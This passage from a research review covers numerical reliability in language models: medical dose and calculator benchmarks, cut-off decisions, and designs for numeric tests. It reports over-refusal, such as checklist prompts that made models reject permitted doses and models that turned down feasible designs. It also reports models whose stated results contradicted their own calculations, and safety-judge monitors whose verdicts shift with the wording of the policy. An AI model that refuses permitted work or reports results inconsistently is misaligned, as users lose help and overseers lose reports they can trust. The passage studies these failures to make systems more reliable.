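| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |
| Adjustment for sex, age or similar missing | 148 | 44 | 93 | 43 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 107 | 181 | 83 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Rounding | 11 | 35 | 17 | 22 |

Having the model write a program removed most of the arithmetic errors but left the formula errors. It also hardly reduced the unit errors, whereas supplying the formula nearly halved them. Many unit errors therefore probably came from misidentifying the unit the formula required rather than from converting incorrectly. Neither method did much to reduce errors in reading the note.

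These counts are rough because another language model classified the errors. Its agreement with medical experts ranged from 73% to 90%, depending on the type of error. Using a different model to classify the errors can change the counts a great deal. When the tested model worked without a program, the calculation was the first step to fail in 32% of wrong answers according to one classifying model, and in 7% according to another.

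Newer models with tools do much better on the same task. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added the relevant formula or scoring rules to each question, which raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model that could also run code, from 51.9% to 81.5%. A version with extra guidance reached 82.0%, leaving 198 wrong answers. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, web search and other tools, solved 140 of those questions. Of the remaining 58, Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 to faults in the benchmark, judged 10 unclear and considered 29 likely model errors.

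This implies that GPT-5.2 is 94.7 to 97.4% accurate, assuming it can also solve every question that the weaker model solved. Krohn-Grimberghe did not test this assumption, but it is probably close to correct.

The same audit found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators. One was in the factor for converting fentanyl patches into an equivalent dose of morphine. The benchmark used 0.13, and Krohn-Grimberghe corrected it to 2.4, which is about 18 times as large. A program that does the arithmetic perfectly can therefore still produce a dangerous dose error if a person gave it the wrong constant.

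*MedCalc-Pro* (2026) has since made the task harder. Some of its 2,268 questions need several calculators, use one calculator's result as the input to another, or do not name the calculator. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) trains models to write programs for medical calculations.

### Deciding whether a dose is allowed

Deciding whether to take a dose requires more than a correct calculation. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this decision with DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about the painkillers paracetamol (acetaminophen) and ibuprofen. They took 145 questions from Reddit, adapted 77 from existing data sets and wrote 8 themselves. A typical question is whether someone can take another 500 mg of paracetamol if the first 500 mg did not help.

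The arithmetic is easy, but several limits apply at once. According to the product label, an adult can take 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol every six hours, up to 3,000 mg in 24 hours. A dose can be within the daily total and still be too large or too early. Two people labeled every question using rules like these and agreed on 96.5% of them. The right answer was yes for 74 questions and no for 114. The other 42 were ambiguous, usually because they left out needed information, such as the time of the last dose in the Reddit example.

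Kousar and colleagues asked each of eight models every question five times and used the model's most common answer to each question. The false approval rate is the share of prohibited doses that a model approved.

| Model | Accuracy | False approval rate | Ambiguous questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% |
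| Mistral 7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety. A program that always answered no would score 49.6%, the same as Llama 3 8B and better than Mistral 7B, and it would never approve a prohibited dose. Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini have nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. A model can also have a low false approval rate without clearly rejecting most prohibited doses. GPT-5.6 Terra clearly rejected only 48.2% of them and called most of the others ambiguous.

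When asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, GPT-4o-mini said yes because the total of 4,000 mg was within the usual daily maximum. It did not check the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. When asked about taking 1,500 mg at once, it rejected that dose and correctly gave 1,000 mg as the usual limit. So the model could state the single-dose limit but did not apply it when the question also involved a daily total. It rated its confidence at 9 out of 10 both times.

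Asking the models the same questions again would not have exposed many of these mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most consistent model, gave its most common answer 93.6% of the time, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of the questions.

Kousar and colleagues set the reasoning effort of the two newest models in the study, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, to "none". They limited every answer to 512 tokens and asked for an explanation of one or two sentences. An explanation that short can't list each earlier dose and check each limit. The results show how these models behave when they answer quickly, and probably understate what they can do with more reasoning. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

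Some answers may also have been marked wrong because the models didn't have the labeling rules. The human labelers had a guide that included instructions to mark most questions about side effects as ambiguous and to apply a product's own daily limit instead of the general maximum of 4,000 mg. The standard version of the test didn't include either instruction for the models.

Kousar and colleagues then tried two additions to the prompt. A checklist told the models to check the strength, the proposed and earlier doses, the time between them, the 24-hour total and any missing information. A sheet of drug facts supplied the limits and warnings from the product labels. The table gives the median change across the eight models, in percentage points:

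| Addition | Accuracy | False approval rate | Ambiguous questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | −0.2 | −9.2 | +25.0 |
| Drug facts | +3.7 | 0.0 | −13.1 |
| Both | +3.0 | −6.1 | −2.4 |

The checklist made every model more cautious, sometimes far too cautious. GPT-5.4 mini no longer approved any prohibited dose, but its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, lower than it would have scored by always answering yes. The drug facts made every model more accurate, but six of the eight became worse at recognizing ambiguous questions. Listing limits in the prompt may make a model more likely to apply them even when it lacks the information to do so.

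If the models approved prohibited doses mainly because they did not know the limits, giving them the drug facts, which include those limits, should have lowered the false approval rate. The median rate did not change, and the best accuracy any model reached with the drug facts was 67.0%.

Ordinary software has the opposite weakness. It enforces limits reliably only if something else gives it the right inputs. Kousar and colleagues wrote a simple program that extracted doses and times from the questions and checked them against fixed limits. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it got 34.2% of those right. Most of its failures occurred because it couldn't find the times in people's informal descriptions.

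### How much comes from the representation of numbers

The errors in these studies can be sorted by the step at which they occur:

| Step | Example of an error | Could the number code cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the rule | Leaving out the distance correction for radiation | Unlikely |
| Find the values | Using a blood value from an earlier visit | Unlikely, unless the model miscopies a digit |
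| Convert units | Treating 134 µmol/L of creatinine as 134 mg/dL | Possibly |
| Calculate | Writing 13.32 gray instead of 1.332 | Possibly |
| Compare with each limit | Approving 2,000 mg at once because the daily total is allowed | Unlikely |
| Notice missing information | Approving a dose without knowing the time of the last one | No |

When Llama 3.1 8B worked without help, 26% of its errors were in arithmetic, unit conversion or rounding. This is a rough upper limit on the share caused by how the model represents numbers, setting aside the occasional miscopied digit. The true share is probably lower, because knowing the formula prevented many of the unit errors, and the arithmetic errors include mistakes such as doing operations in the wrong order.

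The false approvals in DoseBench are also too frequent to come mainly from errors in comparing numbers. In Levy and Geva's tests, Llama 3 8B chose the wrong number in 3 to 8% of pairs that differed in a single digit. In DoseBench, it approved 36.0% of prohibited doses, even though these decisions mostly involve round numbers that are far apart. In the case of the 2,000 mg doses, GPT-4o-mini correctly added the two doses and compared the total with 4,000 mg, but those were the wrong two numbers to compare.

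Unit errors could more plausibly come from how models represent quantities. Doctors use blood creatinine to assess the kidneys, and 134 µmol/L is about 1.5 mg/dL, so reading it as 134 mg/dL makes it almost 90 times too high. If models represent concentrations as inconsistently across units as Cacioli found for durations and lengths, a model might fail to represent 134 µmol/L and 134 mg/dL as far apart. But a model that failed to convert the units would make the same error, however it represented numbers.

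The tenfold errors in radiation doses are the strongest candidates for errors caused by how models represent numbers, but they don't fit the known representations well. If a model represents a digit as a position on a circle, an error there would change only that digit. If it represents a quantity as a position on a logarithmic line, a small error would give a similar amount. In all three cases, the models got every digit right but were off by a factor of ten. They may have lost track of a zero or a power of ten while multiplying. Tokenization could contribute, though nobody has tested this explanation. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits the decimals of 0.7499 into 749|9 and those of 0.07499 into 074|99, so the same digits become different tokens.

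Apparently no published study has traced a dose error to a model's internal representation of numbers. Research on the internals of medical models has mostly covered other topics. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as underexplored and studies how models represent groups of drugs, not doses. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) is more relevant because it uses linear probes to recover patients' ages from six medical models, with an R² of at least 0.99 in the best layer. Even if this score holds for ages outside the training data, it does not show how a model uses age to calculate a dose.

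Researchers could use existing methods to find where a dosing error arises. They could collect questions on which an open model gives a dose that is ten times too high, and probe its hidden states for the correct dose, as Štefánik and colleagues did for ordinary arithmetic. If the correct dose is present until the last layers, the error arises when the model writes the number. If the probe finds the wrong dose from the start, they could check how the model represents the inputs to the calculation, such as the concentration or the weight. They could then intervene on the suspected part to test whether it causes the error.

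## Cut-offs, and ways to check a model's numbers

When a decision uses a cut-off, the harm an error does depends on both the size of the error and how close the true value is to the cut-off. Suppose a clinic offers a further test to every patient whose risk of a disease is at least 10%. If a patient's true risk is 11% but a model estimates 9%, the patient doesn't get the test. For a patient whose true risk is 30%, the same error gives an estimate of 28%, and the patient still gets the test.

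If a model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that it puts a risk $p$ on the wrong side of a cut-off $\tau$ is

$$P(\text{wrong side})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|p-\tau|}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\sigma=0.02$ and a cut-off of 0.10, the chance that the model's estimate falls on the wrong side of the cut-off is 31% for a true risk of 0.11, 0.6% for 0.15, and almost zero for 0.30. Rounding can make this worse. A model that rounds to multiples of 5% reports 10% for both 0.09 and 0.11, so both cases get the same decision, which depends on whether the rule is "at least 10%" or "more than 10%".

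Wrong decisions close to a cut-off are common, but they may not cost much. A standard way to choose a cut-off is to weigh the costs of the two possible mistakes. The expected cost is lowest if the clinic tests whenever

$$p\ \ge\ \tau=\frac{C_{\text{test}}}{C_{\text{miss}}+C_{\text{test}}}$$

where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of missing a sick patient and $C_{\text{test}}$ is the cost of testing a healthy one. A cut-off of 10% suits a clinic that considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. At a risk of 0.11, the expected cost is 0.11 × 9 = 0.99 without the test and 0.89 × 1 = 0.89 with it, so the wrong decision adds only 0.10. At a risk of 0.30 it would add 2.00.

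Some cut-offs do not come from such a calculation. If a family loses an entire benefit when its income passes a limit, an error of one dollar can do as much harm as an error of a thousand.

### When the prompt shows the cut-off

If missing a case became more harmful, the clinic should lower its cut-off but should not change its estimate of each patient's risk. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep their estimates separate from their cut-offs when they review computer code. Four models read proposed code changes, half of which had failed an automated test. For each change, a model reported the probability that the change would fail the test and decided whether to accept it.

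Some prompts described both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which gives a cut-off of 0.50. Others described accepting a faulty change as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and included the resulting cut-off of 1/11, or about 0.091. The prompts were otherwise identical, including a note in which a second model had marked the change as "warning" or "clear".

The reported probabilities differed between the two prompts by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Part of this difference arises because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kudum and colleagues measured this variation on 40 cases per model. The last column of the table shows how often each model reported exactly the printed figure in 80 cases marked "clear".

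| Model | Average change when costs and cut-off change | Average change when the prompt stays the same | Exact copies of 0.091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.4 points | 15.4 points | 1 of 80 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 0 of 80 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.4 | 10.5 | 0 of 80 |

For DeepSeek, the difference between the first two columns could be due to chance. For the other three models, the new costs and cut-off clearly had an effect.

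Mistral never reported 0.091 in 80 matched cases where the prompt did not print it. When the cut-off was a stricter 0.048, Mistral reported exactly 0.048 in 18 of 40 cases, DeepSeek did so in 4, and the other two models never did. The cut-off follows from the costs and contains no information about the code, so it should not affect the estimate. Mistral may have copied the number or anchored on it. It rejected the change every time it reported the printed figure, so it may also have decided to reject the change first and then written a probability to match.

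Copying is therefore mostly limited to one model, but three of the four lowered their estimates by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points when faulty changes became more expensive. This is the dangerous direction, because a model that lowers its estimate from 0.15 to 0.08 accepts a change it should have rejected.

To measure the damage, Kudum and colleagues used code to apply the strict cut-off to each prompt's estimates separately. The table shows the average loss per pair of one good and one faulty change. Rejecting every change would give a loss of 1.

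| Model | Model's own decisions | Code, with estimates from the 10:1 prompt | Code, with estimates from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Applying the rule in code hardly helped when the estimates came from the prompt with the strict cut-off. Most of the improvement came from using estimates the models made without seeing it. The costs and the cut-off changed together, so the study can't show which distorted the estimates. It also covers only code review and does not include the newest models of late 2026.

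### Keeping the estimate and the rule apart

A developer can avoid this distortion by asking for the estimate before the model sees any costs or cut-offs, then using code to compare the estimate with the cut-off. The developer can then use the same estimate with several cut-offs, and check its calibration without worrying that a new policy has changed what the number means.

Kudum and colleagues built such a system and added a risk score from a second model. When both mistakes carried the same penalty, the system accepted 58 to 68% of the changes, with a penalty of 0.69 to 0.85 per pair. With the 10:1 penalties, it accepted none. Separating the two steps removes one source of error, but it can't make a weak estimate precise enough for a strict cut-off.

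Smaller models may also fail at the comparison. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the model's own answer to a question, the probability that the answer was correct, and an instruction to give the answer only if this probability was above a threshold. Moon raised the threshold from 50% to 90%. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. Two models with 14 billion parameters scored 0.31 and 0.46.

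The larger models in the code-review study had less trouble comparing their estimates with the cut-off. The decisions of Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 were consistent with their own estimates and the printed cut-off in 88 to 98% of cases. Using code for the comparison is therefore most useful with small models, while hiding the cut-off can help with larger models too.

### Stricter and reworded rules

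Many rules contain no number. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studied models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether they were safe under a written policy. The strict version of the policy used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", and the lenient version used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations".

Switching from the strict to the lenient version of the policy changed 32 to 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Of these 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy in ways that three annotators agreed kept its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model they tested, the changes did not exceed that variation.

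The paper concludes that the judges respond about equally to real and cosmetic changes, but its figures show a much stronger response to real ones. Its thresholds are also stated in words rather than numbers, so the results do not show whether a model would treat 9.9% and 10.1% differently under a 10% rule.

### Calculators and code

A calculator prevents most arithmetic errors, but a model may fail to act on the result. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems in which a steel beam had to carry a load or a disk had to spin at a certain speed. In half of them, the load or speed would have made the beam collapse or the disk burst, so the correct answer was "cannot solve".

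Claude Opus 5 calculated these limits almost perfectly when asked for them separately, but it rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams. In one reply, it wrote that the load was about 30% above the limit and still marked the problem as solved. Giving Opus 5 a Python tool made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 impossible problems it accepted with the tool, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

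Opus 5 caught more impossible designs when it was asked a narrower question. Yang and Wang gave it 40 new impossible designs, and it accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer. When they asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 and raised no false alarms. Developers could therefore ask about the limit separately before they use a model's full answer.

The strongest models of late 2026 did not have this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, and GPT-6 Astra rejected 69, even though some designs exceeded the limit by only 0.01%. None of the three rejected a possible design. The tests covered only two kinds of mechanical problem, but they show that language models do not inevitably accept visible violations.

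A calculator also can't correct a wrong input. *GT-FENG* (2026) describes wrong answers that match a real rule from the wrong place or time, such as the income limit for a benefit in another state. Suppose the limit is \$2,000 a month in a family's state and \$2,400 in a neighboring state. If the family earns \$2,200 and the model looks up the neighboring state's limit, the calculator will correctly find that 2,200 is less than 2,400, and the model will approve a claim it should reject. A calculator can't supply a missing fact either, such as when a patient took the last dose.

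### Circuits built into a model

Some researchers put the calculator inside the model, so that the model does not have to call another program. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) added circuits for exact arithmetic to two open models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Sah calculated the circuits' weights from formulas instead of training them. The circuit reads the digits, computes the answer and writes it, and then the model continues the sentence as usual.

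On additions, subtractions and multiplications with numbers of up to six digits, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 97.1% in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and from 47.3% to 99.5% in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The added weights make up less than 0.06% of each model. The circuits never switched on in the 10,534 texts where they should have stayed off.

Those texts included decimals, numbers with commas, quantities with units, chains of several operations, and numbers of seven or more digits. The circuits ignore all of these by design, and the main version does not divide. Working out that 100 mg of dipyrone at 250 mg/ml is 0.4 ml requires units, division and a decimal answer, so this circuit would not help.

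Dietz and Klakow built a calculator module into Llama 3.1 8B that reached 98 to 99% accuracy on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers of up to five digits. But a trained component must first find the right numbers and operation in the text. This was easy in the tests, which used simple patterns such as "What is 892 - 8?", and Dietz and Klakow left word problems to future work. A patient's notes may contain dozens of numbers, and if the component chose the wrong one, the answer would be wrong even if the arithmetic was correct.

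### Limits in ordinary software

Software can enforce a limit whatever the model writes. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) compared two ways of handling 300 invented banking cases with Llama 3.1 70B. In the first, the model read a written policy and made every decision. In the second, fixed rules in code decided some cases, such as by escalating any transaction above \$1 million with a risk score above 0.7. Other code checked the model's reasoning and controlled which options it could choose.

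Accuracy rose from 42% with the written policy to 91% with the version that used code. The fixed rules decided only a third of the cases, so they can't explain the whole gain. The correct answers also came from a set of rules, which may have favored the version with code. When the researchers moved most of the risk scores close to the rules' thresholds, accuracy fell to 34% for the written policy and 64% for the version with code. Code compares 0.69 with 0.70 as reliably as 0.2 with 0.7, but the model still had to decide roughly half of these cases.

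Software helps more if it also fetches the numbers. *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (2026) describes a program that answers questions about air quality. In an early version, the language model compared sensor readings with official limits. It once reported 0.64 ppm of volatile organic compounds, below a limit of 0.8 ppm. The sensor had measured 1.25 ppm, and the limit was 0.102 ppm. When the developers told the model to cite its source for each limit, it invented another limit. They then had code look up the reading and the limit and compare them. These examples come from development and do not show how often such errors occur.

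Code can also make mistakes at a cut-off. Most programming languages store decimals in binary, where 0.1 and 0.2 have no exact form and add up to slightly more than 0.3. A program that adds doses of 0.1 g and 0.2 g and compares the total with a limit of 0.3 g may report an overdose. Kudum and colleagues found that comparing their figures in binary would have changed 66 of Mistral's decisions, largely because Mistral often reported exactly the printed cut-off. Exact decimals, or whole numbers of a smaller unit, such as 100 mg and 200 mg, avoid this error.

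Fixed limits also depend on a person or program extracting the facts correctly, and the dose-checking program in Kousar and colleagues' study mostly failed to do this.

### One unit and one notation

If the prompt uses "900 mg" and "1000 mg" instead of "0.9 g" and "1,000 mg", the model doesn't have to convert units or interpret a comma. Rewriting the numbers with code is easy and should help small models most, since those in Yuchi and colleagues' study made mistakes only when the notations differed.

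Some unit conversions need more information than the reading and the limit provide. The air-quality assistant therefore compares a reading with a limit only if both use the same unit. Otherwise it reports the reading as "unrated", because converting a mass of gas per cubic meter to parts per million requires an assumption that the program can't check. This is less convenient than a guess, but the user can tell that no comparison was made.

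Using a single unit throughout does not help if the original label is wrong. A child who weighs 33 pounds weighs about 15 kg and needs 150 mg of a drug dosed at 10 mg per kilogram. If someone enters the weight as 33 kg, the units are consistent but the calculated dose is 330 mg.

### Asking the model again

DeepSeek's estimates in the code-review study changed by 15 points on average when Kudum and colleagues repeated the same prompt. When a model's answers vary this much, a single answer is weak evidence of which side of a cut-off a close case falls on. As with pooled forecasts, averaging several answers reduces only the part of the error that varies from one answer to the next.

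Suppose the model's answers for the patient with a true risk of 0.11 vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the answers are right on average, a single answer falls below the cut-off of 0.10 in 31% of cases, and the average of nine answers in only 7%. But if the answers center on 0.09, a single answer falls below the cut-off in 69% of cases and the average of nine in 93%, so averaging makes the wrong decision more likely.

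Repeated answers are more useful as a warning. If they fall on both sides of the cut-off, the program can pass the case to a person. Answers that all agree may still be wrong, as they often were in the dose tests.

### Comparing internal and stated values

A probe could warn the user when the number inside a model differs from the number it writes. But Štefánik and colleagues' probes misread the number in 26% of correct multiplications. On radiation doses, the strongest models made about one tenfold error in 700 answers. A probe that was equally unreliable there would raise more than 180 false alarms for every such error, and users would soon ignore it.

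Researchers have not tested such warnings on decisions near a cut-off. The closest evidence comes from Moon, who used a simpler internal signal. After a model answered a factual question, Moon asked it whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to each option. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these probabilities into an estimated chance that the answer was right, and had code discard every answer whose estimate fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the code kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right.

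The method depended on the questions used to fit the conversion. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to another with a threshold of 75%, fewer than 75% of the remaining answers were right, and the model would have scored better by answering nothing. A hospital using an internal signal would therefore have to calibrate it on its own kind of cases and recheck it when those cases changed.

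### A test set for numerical reliability

Developers can build a test from failures that researchers have already found. Each row of the table contains one worked case, and a program can generate hundreds more by changing the numbers.

| Known failure | Test case | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on notation or units | The limit for a single dose is 1 g. May the patient take 900 mg? 0.9 g? 9 × 10² mg? | Yes to all three |
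| Decisions go wrong near a limit | Patients get a test if their risk is at least 10%. Does a patient with a risk of exactly 9.9% get it? Exactly 10.1%? | No, then yes |
| Similar digits hide a difference in size | The limit is 500 mg. May the patient take 375 mg? 475 mg? 575 mg? | Yes, yes, no |
| An irrelevant number changes an estimate | Estimate a patient's risk of a rash from a description. Ask again with "The order number is 40" added | The same estimate, apart from ordinary variation |

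In the first row, a model should pass only if it gets all three versions right. If each question were scored separately, a model that approves 900 mg but refuses 0.9 g would get 50% on those two, which hides that it contradicts itself.

Yang and Wang's design is a good one to follow for pairs on either side of a limit. They placed cases from 0.01% to 30% above a limit and at the same distances below it, which shows how close to the limit a model remains reliable. The question should say that the numbers are exact, because a model could otherwise reasonably treat a tiny excess as rounding. The limits should also vary, so that 10.1% is sometimes too high and sometimes acceptable. In an earlier set of Yang and Wang's problems, the size of the stated load or speed was almost enough to identify the impossible ones without calculation, a clue they removed from the new set.

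Each dose in the third row differs from the next by one digit and by 100 mg, but only the second change crosses the limit. A model that reacts to every changed digit would fail on the first pair of doses, and a model that treats similar strings as equal would fail on the second.

To test whether an irrelevant number, such as an order number, changes the estimate, developers also need to run the unchanged prompt several times. A rise from 5% to 12% after adding the order number means little if the estimate also varies by 7 points between identical prompts. They can test the effect of a cut-off stated in the prompt in the same way, by asking for the estimate with no cut-off, with a 10% cut-off and with a 50% cut-off.

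The score should count wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. GPT-6 Luna rejected 19 of Yang and Wang's 20 impossible beams, but it also rejected 18 of the 38 possible beams and disks. Developers should also ask each question alone and as part of a longer task, since Opus 5 did much better when it had only one thing to decide.

Finding rare errors requires a large test. A model that makes one mistake in 700 answers has a 65% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake. Developers would need about 2,100 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
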